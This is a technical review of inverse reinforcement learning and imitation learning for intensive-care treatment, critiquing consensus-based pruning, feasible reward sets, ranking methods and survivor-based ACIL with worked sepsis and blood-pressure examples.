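Because the score depends only on the average, a serious mistake can go unnoticed in a long stay. A single loss of 0.5 among 50 otherwise perfect decisions gives 0.99, a better score than that of a short stay with three small losses. Unlike a Q-value, the score also covers only one step ahead, so an antibiotic that takes a day to work may appear hardly better than no treatment.

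The method also only partly avoids the problem of who treats whom. The probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ come from the records, so unrecorded differences between patients can distort the score, just as they distort the simulator in batch AIRL.

Bovenzi and colleagues call this approach deviation-based pruning. They also considered likelihood-based pruning, which is meant to drop the trajectories that are least likely under the policy from the first run, but found that it handled departures from the policy badly. Their formula suggests a reason:

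$$L=\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)^{I_t}$$

Here $I_t$ is 1 if the clinician followed the policy at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A step that departs from the policy contributes a factor of 1, while a step that follows it contributes a probability, which can only lower the product. If each probability is 0.2, the product is 0.008 for a clinician who follows the policy for three steps and 1 for one who never follows it. As printed, the formula gives higher values to the trajectories that pruning should remove.

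### What pruning changed

The researchers tried keeping 20%, 50% and 80% of trajectories, and their main results use 50%. For patients with low blood pressure, the table compares the 25 states with the highest rewards and the 25 with the lowest. ALT and AST are enzymes that leak into the blood when the liver is damaged. The last column comes from a control run that removed half the trajectories at random.

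| Average | Best states, before and after pruning | Worst states, before and after pruning | Change in worst states, random pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 1.95, 1.98 | 4.53, 5.30 | +0.03 |
| ALT (U/L) | 121, 123 | 400, 813 | +18 |
| AST (U/L) | 201, 203 | 858, 2,067 | +25 |
| Heart rate (per minute) | 79, 81 | 95, 103 | −1 |
| Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | 68.6, 68.8 | 75.3, 76.5 | −12.7 |

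Pruning by score shifted the lowest rewards to patients with much more severe liver damage. Random pruning did not, so the score picks out something systematic. The best states hardly changed. The blood pressure results are a concern because the study is about low blood pressure, yet the worst states have a higher average blood pressure than the best. Blood pressure in the worst states also varies implausibly (a standard deviation of 41 mmHg), so some recording errors probably remained after the data were cleaned.

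Bovenzi and colleagues report that pruning helps across a wide range of retention rates. The results for the 20% setting, which seems to mean keeping only a fifth of trajectories, make this doubtful. The average heart rate in the states with the highest reward rose from 77 to 103, and creatinine and lactate also rose, so by these measures those states had become less healthy.

The sepsis results are harder to interpret. After pruning, the average heart rate in the best states fell from 91 to 86 and varied less, which looks like an improvement, but the average oxygen concentration patients were breathing in those states rose from 97% to 100%. Room air is 21% oxygen, and doctors give pure oxygen to people who are very ill, so either the reward reflects something other than recovery or the oxygen records are faulty.

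Pruning also changed which treatments the policy recommends in some states. Bovenzi and colleagues correctly point out that the two rewards therefore can't be equivalent in the way that potential shaping allows, but this doesn't show which is closer to good care.

### Which patients appeared to gain

Bovenzi and colleagues next estimated how much more reward patients would collect under the new policy. For low blood pressure, they found a gain in every group. These gains are in the learned reward, not survival. A policy that maximises a reward will normally collect more of it than the clinicians did, so a gain in every group is close to guaranteed.

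The more interesting claim is that some groups would gain more than others, but the paper is inconsistent about which condition this applies to. The introduction describes similar gains across groups for patients with low blood pressure and uneven gains for those with sepsis, with Black patients gaining more than White patients. The results section reports the opposite, with differences between groups for low blood pressure and none for sepsis. The results section is probably right, because it includes the statistics.

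For low blood pressure, the gap between Black and White patients was 0.0098 (p = 0.026), or about half a percent of the reward's range. Patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, would gain 0.0111 more than those on Medicare, which mainly covers older people (p = 0.0098). Single patients would gain 0.0138 more than married ones. The researchers tested four characteristics in two conditions, and a standard correction for eight tests requires a p-value below about 0.006. The overall p-value for marital status is well below that threshold, but insurance is just above it at 0.007 and race is further above it at 0.036.

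Even a solid difference would need careful interpretation. White patients make up 86% of the low-blood-pressure group, so the consensus mostly reflects how doctors treated them. The result means that Black patients' care was further from this consensus. Bovenzi and colleagues take this as a sign of worse care, in line with other research on racial disparities, but it could also reflect a different mix of illnesses.

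The researchers checked one outcome, death in hospital, and found that the trajectories they dropped were no more or less likely to end in it (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). They argue that death is a crude measure and that the return of normal vital signs or the length of stay might be more informative. This is fair, but if half the trajectories really contained seriously worse treatment, one would expect some effect on deaths.

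### Comparing one patient group with another

A more direct way to look for unequal care is to learn a policy from one group of patients and apply it to another. In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) propose this for sepsis, using 9,306 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV and 54,594 patients from the Mass General Brigham hospitals. For example, a policy trained on men's records would predict how doctors would have treated each woman if she had been a man with the same measurements. A difference between that prediction and her recorded treatment is a possible disparity.

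One measure they suggest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

where $p$ is the actual share of patients given each treatment and $q$ the predicted share. If doctors gave vasopressors to 30% of women in some state and the men's policy predicts 40%, the divergence is 0.022, and it would be zero if the shares matched. This comparison doesn't require either group's care to be good, which makes it a safer basis for claims about inequality than distance from a consensus.

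So far the project has mostly been a plan. In an earlier abstract with the same aim, *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Treatment by Learning the Expert Policy*, Jeong and colleagues report only how well behaviour cloning predicts treatments (an area under the ROC curve of 0.83). They leave the comparison between groups and the results for GAIL and IRL to future work. Their IRL version would also use outcomes, penalising death and dangerously low or high blood pressure.

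They plot average treatment over time, and women generally received less vasopressor than men but similar amounts of fluid. The plots don't adjust for how ill the patients were. A proper test would also apply the men's policy to men left out of its training data, because some of the gap between its predictions and women's actual treatment will be ordinary prediction error.

### When most clinicians are wrong

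Pruning by consensus is circular. Suppose doctors start a drug late in 70% of patients and early in 30%, and early is better. The first run of IRL learns to favour the late start, so the patients treated early get the lowest scores, and keeping only the top half of trajectories removes them all. In the remaining data, all the doctors appear to agree on starting late, so the second run favours the worse choice even more strongly.

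Shared mistakes of this kind are common enough to matter. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, examined 3,017 articles on randomised trials and found 396 established practices that were no better than an older or lesser alternative, 45 of them in critical care. About a quarter of the trials that tested an established practice had this result, though researchers tend to run such trials on practices they already doubt.

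National guidelines, for example, recommended thigh-length compression stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those with stockings and 10.5% of those without, and adverse events were more common with stockings (5% versus 1%). Before that trial, doctors who left the stockings off would have received a lower consensus score.

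Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the first model can make it remove the wrong trajectories. They suggest repeating the first run from several random starting points and dropping only the trajectories that score badly every time, or removing fewer trajectories per round over more rounds. Either change would make the ranking depend less on chance, but wouldn't help with a mistake that most doctors make, because it would appear in every run.

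### How often is an unusual decision a poor one?

The opposite failure is to drop a choice that was rare but sound. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2013) offers some direct evidence on how often this might happen. It describes a system that raised alerts when a decision was unusual compared with past care, in records from 4,486 heart-surgery patients. A panel of experts reviewed 222 of the alerts and judged between 25% and 66% justified, depending on the type of decision, with the highest rate for the most unusual decisions. Being unusual is therefore a useful warning sign, but even in the best case about a third of the alerts were false. Some unusual decisions may rest on facts missing from the record, which is the explanation Benac and colleagues prefer.

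A study of MIMIC-IV itself suggests that dropping half the trajectories is far too much. For *RealICU*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked senior intensive-care physicians, who knew what happened later, to review 94 stays. Of 2,196 recorded actions, the physicians rated 72% as best practice, 22% as acceptable and 5% as potentially harmful. These figures are approximate, because the sample came mostly from busy periods and excluded those on which the reviewers disagreed.

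The 22% is a problem for any score that measures distance from a single best treatment, because the score would penalise reasonable alternatives. Dropping whole trajectories would waste data, even with only 5% of actions harmful. If harmful actions occurred at random at that rate, a stay with 20 decisions would contain at least one about two-thirds of the time. Removing all of those stays would discard most of the data, and the reviewers found nearly all of the discarded decisions acceptable or better.

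### Weighting decisions instead of dropping patients

Later work therefore keeps the poorer trajectories but gives them less influence. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) tested two such methods on the task of preventing septic shock, using records from three hospital sources, including MIMIC. Both methods measure a trajectory's quality by patient outcomes rather than by agreement with peers.

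The first method, HALIDE, gives each trajectory a weight between 0 and 1. On MIMIC, HALIDE trained on all trajectories predicted treatments slightly better than an earlier method trained on only the good ones (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.87 against 0.85). The difference is small compared with the variation between runs. On another, smaller dataset, HALIDE scored lower when trained on all trajectories (0.63) than on only the good ones (0.72). So dropping poor trajectories can still work better, at least for predicting treatments.

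The second method, CCHAL, weights individual decisions. It gives a decision more weight if similar decisions tend to occur in trajectories that ended well. It also gives more weight to states where doctors whose patients avoided shock chose differently from doctors whose patients went into shock. Even a common choice has little influence if both groups make it equally often. CCHAL beat the methods Islam compared it with on the other two hospital datasets and roughly tied with the best of them on MIMIC.

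Because CCHAL uses outcomes, it may detect a mistake that most doctors make, provided some doctors avoid it and their patients do better. But using outcomes also means that an experienced intensivist can again look worse for treating the sickest patients. Islam reduces this problem by comparing only patients who began at a similar risk of shock, which helps to the extent that the record captures how ill they were.

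## Recovering goals from several clinicians when none is optimal

Islam's methods use patient outcomes to weight decisions. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead ask the researcher to set a limit on how far each clinician might fall short of the best possible care. They then find the goals that are consistent with all of these limits. No clinician has to be optimal, and the errors don't have to be random. A doctor can make the same mistake every day or slip only occasionally, as long as the total effect of the mistakes stays within the stated limit.

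### Keeping every reward that fits

A feasible reward set contains all the rewards under which the recorded behaviour would be optimal, so it replaces the single best guess of most IRL methods. Kim and colleagues loosen the definition to allow for error. For clinician $k$, with occupancy measure $d_k$, they keep every reward $R$ that satisfies

$$\max_{d}\;R\cdot d\;-\;R\cdot d_k\;\le\;\epsilon_k$$

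$R\cdot d$ is the average discounted reward of a policy with occupancy measure $d$. The left side is therefore the clinician's shortfall from the best policy, and $\epsilon_k$ is her declared limit on that shortfall. The final set contains only the rewards that keep every clinician within her limit. Rewards can't be negative and must sum to 1 over all state-treatment pairs. The sum is fixed because otherwise dividing every reward by a large enough number would bring any clinician within her limit.

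Take a single decision between treatments A and B, with rewards $p$ and $1-p$, and a clinician who chooses A with probability $q$. If A is better, she loses $2p-1$ each time she gives B, so her shortfall is $(1-q)(2p-1)$. If B is better, it is $q(1-2p)$. Keeping both below $\epsilon$ gives

$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{q}\Big)\;\le\;p\;\le\;\frac12\Big(1+\frac{\epsilon}{1-q}\Big)$$

Suppose Dr Reid gives A to 75% of patients and falls short by at most 0.05. Then $p$ lies between 0.467 and 0.6. Dr Shah gives A to 95% and falls short by at most 0.02, which raises the lower end to 0.489. The combined range of 0.489 to 0.6 doesn't show which treatment is better, because B is better whenever $p$ is below 0.5. But giving everyone A would lose at most about 0.02, while giving everyone B could lose 0.2.

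The upper end of the range for $p$ comes from Reid, the less consistent of the two. If A were much better than B, giving B to a quarter of her patients would have caused a loss of more than 0.05. From Shah's record alone, $p$ could be as high as 0.7.

Adding more clinicians like these would never show which treatment is better, because their choices would still be nearly optimal if $p$ were just below 0.5. One perfect clinician would be enough. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the researcher has such an expert and knows who it is. If the expert always gives A, then $p$ is at least 0.5, and Reid's record still implies that it is below 0.6. The expert's choices show which treatment is better, and the imperfect clinicians' choices limit how much better it can be. Poiani and colleagues find that imperfect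 clinicians narrow the set of possible goals most when they behave very differently from the expert but do nearly as well.

Proof that a clinician makes mistakes can also help. Suppose an audit shows that Reid falls short by at least 0.02. If B were better, Reid would be giving the worse treatment to 75% of patients, and B would have to be better by at least 0.027 for that loss to occur. Shah would then fall short by at least 0.025, which is over her limit. So A must be better, with $p$ between 0.54 and 0.6. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define feasible sets with both a lower and an upper limit on the expert's error.

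### When another clinician narrows the set

Adding a clinician never enlarges the set of surviving rewards, since it only adds another condition. The set shrinks exactly when some surviving reward would put the new clinician over her limit. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test. If the other clinicians covered $N$ pairs of state and treatment, and a share $m$ of the new clinician's decisions falls outside those pairs, a limit below $m/N$ is enough to shrink the set. With $m=10\%$ and $N=500$, the test requires a limit below 0.0002. This looks very strict partly because of the scale of the rewards, which average only 0.002 if they sum to 1 over 500 pairs.

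Two theorems bound how wrong the surviving rewards can be, measured by the largest shortfall that the truly best policy would have under any of them.

The closeness bound is small only when the clinicians are nearly optimal. It is the distance between the best policy's occupancy measure and that of some weighted mixture of the clinicians, plus the mixture's average limit. If A is better, Shah's distance from always giving A is $0.05+0.05=0.1$, and adding her limit of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.12. The worst case in the example is about 0.02, so the bound can be loose.

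The coverage bound doesn't need anyone close to optimal. It would suit a hospital where one doctor is excellent with ventilators, another with fluids and nobody with both. The condition is that some clinician exposes each seriously wrong reward $\tilde R$, one under which the best policy falls short by more than $\delta$. To see how, start from a correct reward $R'$ under which this clinician already uses up nearly all of her limit. If switching from $R'$ to $\tilde R$ also increases the best policy's lead over her, then her shortfall under $\tilde R$ is

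$$\underbrace{\text{best policy's shortfall under }\tilde R}_{>\,\delta}+\underbrace{\text{increase in its lead over her}}_{>\,0}+\underbrace{\text{her shortfall under }R'}_{\ge\,\epsilon-\delta}\;>\;\epsilon$$

This puts her over the limit and removes $\tilde R$ from the set. If every seriously wrong reward meets this condition, the worst case is at most $\delta$. The argument requires the declared limits to be almost exact, because a generous limit could keep $\tilde R$ in the set. It also can't help with Reid and Shah, because any reward that puts B ahead of A reduces A's lead over a clinician who sometimes gives B.

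Neither bound rules out a constant reward, which meets every limit because it makes every policy optimal. A small worst case therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on a reward within the limits will be good. To avoid useless rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the one that puts the clinicians' average furthest above a baseline assumed to be much worse, such as random treatment.

### Learning from rankings

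If we knew that Shah's care was better than Reid's, we could also conclude that treatment A is better than B, because Shah gives A more often.

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) present in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, is based on comparisons like this. Someone ranks the trajectories, and the algorithm looks for a reward that explains the ranking. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, the model's probability that $\tau_j$ is better than $\tau_i$ is

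$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)}+e^{R(\tau_j)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward to make the given rankings probable. This rules out a constant reward, which would give equally long trajectories the same total and so couldn't rank them. The learned reward can also give an unseen trajectory a higher total than the best one in the data, so a policy trained on it can do better than any demonstrator.

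With correct rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated up to about 15% of pairs being ranked in the wrong order. When crowd workers ranked pairs of game videos, they matched the true order in only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Going beyond the data is riskier in medicine. If the better-ranked patients received more fluid, the learned reward might favour larger amounts than any clinician gave. Smart Imitator, covered below, applies ranked policies to patients with sepsis and diabetes.

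Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced D-REX, which needs no human ranking, in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. The method clones the demonstrator's policy, replaces a growing share of its actions with random ones, and ranks the noisier versions lower. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks.

D-REX assumes the demonstrator is better than chance, and a mistake shared by most clinicians can break this assumption. In the earlier example, doctors start a drug late in 70% of patients, although starting early is better. Choosing the timing at random would raise early starts from 30% to 50%. This noisier policy would give better care, but D-REX would rank it lower.

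The D-REX paper also proves that the new policy beats the demonstrator if the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than the error in optimising the policy plus $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error in the reward. With $\gamma=0.99$ this multiplier is 200, so improvement is easiest to guarantee over a poor demonstrator.

### How other methods can stay wrong

Kim and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy IRL and ranking methods can both stay wrong by a constant amount, however small the closeness bound is. Their proof for maximum-entropy IRL relies on a majority of bad clinicians. Suppose treatment A is better than treatment B, one clinician gives A to 99% of patients, and nine others always give B. If the algorithm models all ten as equally consistent, with $\alpha=1$, it puts the whole reward on B. The feasible set does much better if the researcher declares a limit of 0.01 for the good clinician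 and 1 for the others, because A's reward then lies between 0.495 and 1 however many bad clinicians there are. Modelling the nine as less consistent in maximum-entropy IRL only raises the number of bad clinicians needed to produce the wrong reward.

The proof for ranking is less worrying because it relies on an incomplete ranking, whereas T-REX normally starts from a full one. The proof uses three treatments and four demonstrators: one who always gives the best treatment, two who nearly always give a second treatment, and one who always gives a third. The ranking places the first three demonstrators above the fourth but doesn't compare the best demonstrator with the middling pair. Two comparisons therefore favour the second treatment and only one favours the best, so the second gets all the reward. Adding the two missing comparisons gives all the reward to the best treatment.

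### Tests on grids and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues did not test their method on clinical data. Their main experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the traveller elsewhere. A demonstrator makes correct use of the portals it knows and otherwise walks as if there were none. In one version, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, so the twentieth is optimal. In the other, each knows only one portal, and no two know the same one. The score measures how far the truly best route falls short of optimal under the learned reward, so lower is better.

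| Demonstrators | Method | Shortfall with 1 | Shortfall with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The result for demonstrators who each know one portal is more impressive, because none of them is close to optimal. It supports the idea that specialists can make up for one another's gaps. But a constant reward would have scored zero, the best possible score on this measure. Every demonstrator had a limit of 0.1, and any reward that gives no pair more than 0.1 meets that limit automatically. The rule for picking one reward from the set probably accounts for much of the result, and the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the limits.

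In the other experiment, a small language model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) learned to score answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. The test was whether the trained model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. It did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing. However, a placeholder is easier to spot than a doctor's mistake, which usually looks like a plausible dose.

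### Where could the error limits come from?

The method needs a limit on how far each clinician falls short of optimal, which hospitals don't have. Poiani and colleagues derive such limits without knowing the reward in a few cases, but their formulas are of little use over long stays. If a clinician is optimal except that she discounts the future at 0.95 instead of 0.99, the formula gives a limit of 160 on a scale where the largest possible shortfall is 100, so it rules nothing out. The formula for a clinician whose treatments suit slightly different patients rules something out only if the transition probabilities differ by less than about half a percentage point in total. A third formula covers clinicians who almost copy the optimal expert, but using it requires having that expert.

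Expert review is a more practical source. The physicians who reviewed stays for RealICU rated about 5% of actions as potentially harmful. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, making a harmful choice 5% of the time lowers the average reward by at most 0.05. Such a review could therefore supply a rough limit on the loss, if the reviewers are right and the losses from merely acceptable choices are negligible. Over a whole stay the loss can be larger, because one bad dose may reduce the rewards from later decisions.

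Clinicians' outcomes could also provide limits, but only relative to the best clinician observed and after adjusting for who treats the sickest patients. The theory assumes that all clinicians start with the same mix of patients. In intensive care, several doctors may also share one patient, which makes it hard to tell whose occupancy measure the record describes.

When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the reward performs and how often it violates them. Setting the limits too low is dangerous because the method may give no warning. Suppose B is better and $p$ is 0.4. Reid's true shortfall is then 0.15 and Shah's is 0.19, but the researcher sets their limits at 0.05 and 0.02. The estimated range for $p$ remains 0.489 to 0.6, which excludes the true value. A researcher who gives everyone A expects to lose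 at most 0.02 but actually loses 0.2. The researcher gets no warning because the set of possible values never becomes empty, since even limits of zero leave $p=0.5$ in it.

Information about the size of the gap between clinicians can expose a contradiction. If Shah outperforms Reid by at least 0.02, then $p$ must be at least 0.55. If the researcher also sets Reid's limit at 0.01, then $p$ can't exceed 0.52. No reward satisfies both conditions, so at least one assumption is wrong.

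Lazzati and colleagues avoid choosing limits in advance by calculating how large a shortfall each candidate reward implies, instead of sorting rewards into feasible and infeasible. With $p=0.6$, Reid falls short by 0.05 and Shah by 0.01, and a senior doctor could judge whether those shortfalls are believable. Lazzati and colleagues developed this measure because feasible sets can't be learned efficiently without further assumptions when there are very many states. However, their algorithm for fixed records only covers a small, finite number of states, so researchers would first have to group patients' vital signs into clusters.

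Another option is to estimate each person's skill from the data, as Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) do in *Imitating the Imperfect*. They model each demonstrator's decisions as a mixture, in unknown proportions, of one good policy and one bad policy that all demonstrators share. They train a classifier to predict who made each decision, then use its predictions to estimate which decisions are good and how skilled each demonstrator is. In simulated control tasks, this worked even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's decisions came from the good policy. However, doctors are unlikely to share a single bad policy, and the later stage of training requires the learner to take its own actions. The method also needs an expert's input on at least one decision, because otherwise it could swap the good and bad policies and fit the data equally well. This ambiguity is similar to the mirror-image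 explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

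## Learning from survivors and avoiding the treatment of those who died

Expert judgements of clinicians' decisions are scarce, but nearly every hospital record includes the patient's outcome. In *Adversarial Cooperative Imitation Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020) use these outcomes to train a policy to resemble the treatment of survivors and differ from the treatment of those who died. They call the method adversarial cooperative imitation learning (ACIL). They point out that imitation learning had largely ignored patients who died, although these patients' records might show what not to do. For example, the ventilator study by Yu, Liu and Zhao excluded them.

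Wang and colleagues also wanted to avoid the compounding errors of behaviour cloning and the need to set a reward by hand. A reward for survival comes only once per stay, and designing more frequent rewards takes clinical guidance.

### How the two discriminators work

In the patent *Adversarial cooperative imitation learning for dynamic treatment* (Yu and Chen, 2023), ACIL first builds a simulated patient from the records because, like GAIL, it has to try out its policy. The simulator is a variational auto-encoder with two neural networks. The encoder turns the patient's current state and treatment into a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers. The decoder takes a random draw from that distribution, along with the state and treatment, and predicts the next state. Training brings these predictions close to the recorded next states.

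The random draw lets two patients with the same measurements respond differently to the same drug. But unlike the nearest-neighbour simulator in batch AIRL, this one can produce states that no real patient reached.

The adversarial discriminator, $D_a$, estimates the probability that a state-treatment pair comes from a survivor's record rather than from the learner. As in GAIL, the policy is trained to produce pairs that $D_a$ misclassifies as survivors'. The cooperative discriminator, $D_c$, estimates the probability that a pair comes from a survivor or the learner rather than from a patient who died. The policy and $D_c$ are both trained to make the learner's decisions easy to distinguish from those made for patients who died.

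With $+$ for survivors and $-$ for patients who died, one way to write the three-party game is

$$D_a:\;\max\;\mathbb{E}_{+}[\log D_a]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D_a)]$$

$$D_c:\;\max\;\mathbb{E}_{+}[\log D_c]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D_c]+\mathbb{E}_{-}[\log(1-D_c)]$$

$$\pi:\;\min\;\omega_a\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D_a)]-\omega_b\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D_c]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

The weights $\omega_a$ and $\omega_b$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much each discriminator influences the policy. The last term is the usual bonus for varied choices.

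Suppose a high vasopressor dose at a SOFA score of 5 makes up 1% of the learner's decisions, 3% of clinicians' decisions for survivors and 12% of clinicians' decisions for patients who died. The best adversarial discriminator outputs $3/(3+1)=0.75$, which gives the policy a reward of $-\log 0.25=1.39$. The best cooperative discriminator outputs $(1+3)/(1+3+12)=0.25$, which gives a penalty of 1.39. With equal weights, the penalty cancels the reward, even though survivors received this dose three times as often as the learner gives it.

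Yu and Chen state that once both discriminators are as good as they can be, the policy's occupancy measure should be as close as possible to the survivors' and as far as possible from that of the patients who died. They measure distance by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for distributions that don't overlap. The best compromise usually differs from the survivors' treatment, because the policy can get further from the patients who died by exaggerating whatever was different about the survivors' care, whether or not it helped them survive.

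### Agreement with the treatment of survivors

Wang and colleagues tested ACIL on public medical data and report that it improves the likelihood of survival. Yu and Chen write that it "substantially outperformed" earlier ways of generating treatment plans. A later comparison by a team including three of ACIL's original authors found a much smaller advantage on a different measure. *Interpretable Skill Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes through Imitation* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used hourly records of 11,419 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with 43 features per state, to predict the use of intravenous fluids.

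Their main measure is the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of treatments that were both recommended and recorded, divided by the number that were either recommended or recorded. A policy that recommends X and Y when the clinician gave Y and Z scores one third.

| Method | Jaccard coefficient | Area under the ROC curve (micro-average) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.5228 | 0.7848 |
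| GAIL | 0.5286 | 0.7855 |
| ACIL | 0.5302 | 0.7874 |
| Skill learning (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.5487 | 0.8048 |

ACIL's lead over GAIL is 0.0016, which variation between training runs could easily explain. The skill-learning method is a form of behaviour cloning, but it uses data from the three previous hours as well as the present one. Its lead over plain cloning is about 3.5 times ACIL's. A few hours of history therefore seem to help predict treatment more than the records of patients who died.

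Jiang and colleagues scored all the methods only on survivors' records. This is a poor test of ACIL because a policy that avoided fatal mistakes would get no credit for it. A policy that avoided useful treatments because sicker patients receive them would also score only slightly worse, provided those treatments were rare among survivors.

### A variant for alcohol addiction

*Learning and Assessing Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes Through Cooperative Imitation Learning* (2022) applies a similar idea to alcohol addiction, where the examples to avoid are treatments that patients did not respond to. The resulting policy outperformed methods that learned only from successful treatment.

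Addiction research offers a better setting for this than intensive care, because researchers can assign treatments at random. Shah, Coronato and Naeem (2022), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Investigating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regime*, describe a hypothetical trial that randomly assigns patients to start on either medicine or psychological treatment. Non-responders, defined as patients with more than two heavy-drinking days in a set period, are then randomly assigned either to switch to the other treatment or to receive both. Responders move on to telephone monitoring. Because the worst-affected patients are no more likely to get medicine than anyone else, a higher failure rate with medicine would be fair evidence against it.

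Even so, labelling whole trajectories can hide which steps helped. If medicine alone fails and the patient then recovers on both treatments, the learner may treat the failed first step as an example to follow because the trajectory ended well.

### When sicker patients get more treatment

In ordinary hospital records, doctors give the strongest treatments to the patients most likely to die. Suppose 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill patients each need one treatment decision, and the dataset doesn't record severity. Treatment A raises survival among the severely ill from 40% to 50%. The mildly ill survive 95% of the time with or without it. The doctors know this and give A to 80 of the severely ill and 10 of the mildly ill. On average, the results are:

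| Patients | Number | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, given A | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Severe, not given A | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Mild, given A | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Mild, not given A | 90 | 85.5 | 4.5 |
| All | 200 | 143 | 57 |

Treatment A appears in 49.5 of the 143 survivors' records (35%) and in 40.5 of the 57 records of patients who died (71%). A learner without data on severity therefore avoids A, even though A helps. The next table gives the overall survival rate that each policy would produce. The ACIL rows come from solving the game above with equal weights and no entropy bonus.

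| Policy | Severity recorded? | Share given A | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors | – | 80% of severe, 10% of mild | 71.5% |
| Copy all patients' treatment | no | 45% of everyone | 69.8% |
| Copy survivors' treatment | no | 35% of everyone | 69.2% |
| ACIL | no | 13% of everyone | 68.1% |
| ACIL | yes | 94% of severe, 10% of mild | 72.2% |

When severity is missing, every policy does worse than the doctors, and policies that use outcomes do even worse. Copying only the treatment of survivors reduces the use of treatment A, and pushing the policy away from the treatment of patients who died reduces it much further. The simulator has the same bias, because only 55% of the recorded patients who received A survived, compared with 85% of the others.

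The labels are misleading because treatment decided the outcome for few patients. *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (2025) uses the term "always-survivors" for patients who would live under every treatment. If A never harms anyone, 135 of the 143 survivors in the example belong to this group, and only eight survived because of A. Of the 57 patients who died, only two would have lived with a different treatment, but ACIL still uses all 57 as examples of treatment to avoid.

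*Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis Treatment* (2024) relies on the same premise. It trains a policy to choose treatments that differ from those given to patients who died, and adds a model that predicts death.

### Did patients who died receive different care?

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested the premise more directly in *Deconfounding Actor-Critic Network with Policy Adaptation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*. They studied the ventilator settings of 10,843 patients in MIMIC-III and 6,560 in a database from Amsterdam. For each database they trained the same imitation model three times: on survivors, on patients who died within 90 days, and on all patients. They also built a simulated dataset in which they knew the best settings.

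| Trained on | Estimated deaths, MIMIC-III | Estimated deaths, Amsterdam | All three settings correct, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 21% | 26% | 31% |
| Patients who died | 23% | 28% | 27% |
| Everyone | 21% | 25% | 32% |

The model trained on survivors did no better than the model trained on everyone, which suggests that survivors' records are not a much better guide to good treatment. The model trained on patients who died did slightly worse, but in MIMIC-III it had only about a third as many patients to learn from, which might account for some of the gap. Yin and colleagues conclude that clinicians treated the two groups similarly, and that it is "not appropriate" to penalise a treatment merely because the patient later died.

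The estimated death rates come from old records and may have the same bias as the policies. The similarity is also an average over many decisions, so it does not rule out a few serious mistakes that were more common among patients who died. ACIL could in principle detect these mistakes, but it would have to separate them from the much larger differences due to severity of illness.

### What recording severity repairs

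If the dataset in the example records severity, the learner can compare patients who were equally ill. Among the severely ill, A appears in 83% of survivors' records and 77% of the records of patients who died. Among the mildly ill, it appears in 10% of the records in both groups. ACIL now gives A to 94% of the severely ill, and survival rises to 72.2%, slightly above the doctors' 71.5%. Learning from deaths can therefore improve on clinicians' decisions if the data are good enough.

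The evidence for A is weak, however. With 100 severely ill patients, a gap between 83% and 77% is smaller than one standard error, so chance could easily reverse it. The expected gap would reach two standard errors only with more than 600 severely ill patients. Hospital databases are large enough for that, but not for each comparison once the data are divided among 25 possible treatments and hundreds of patient states.

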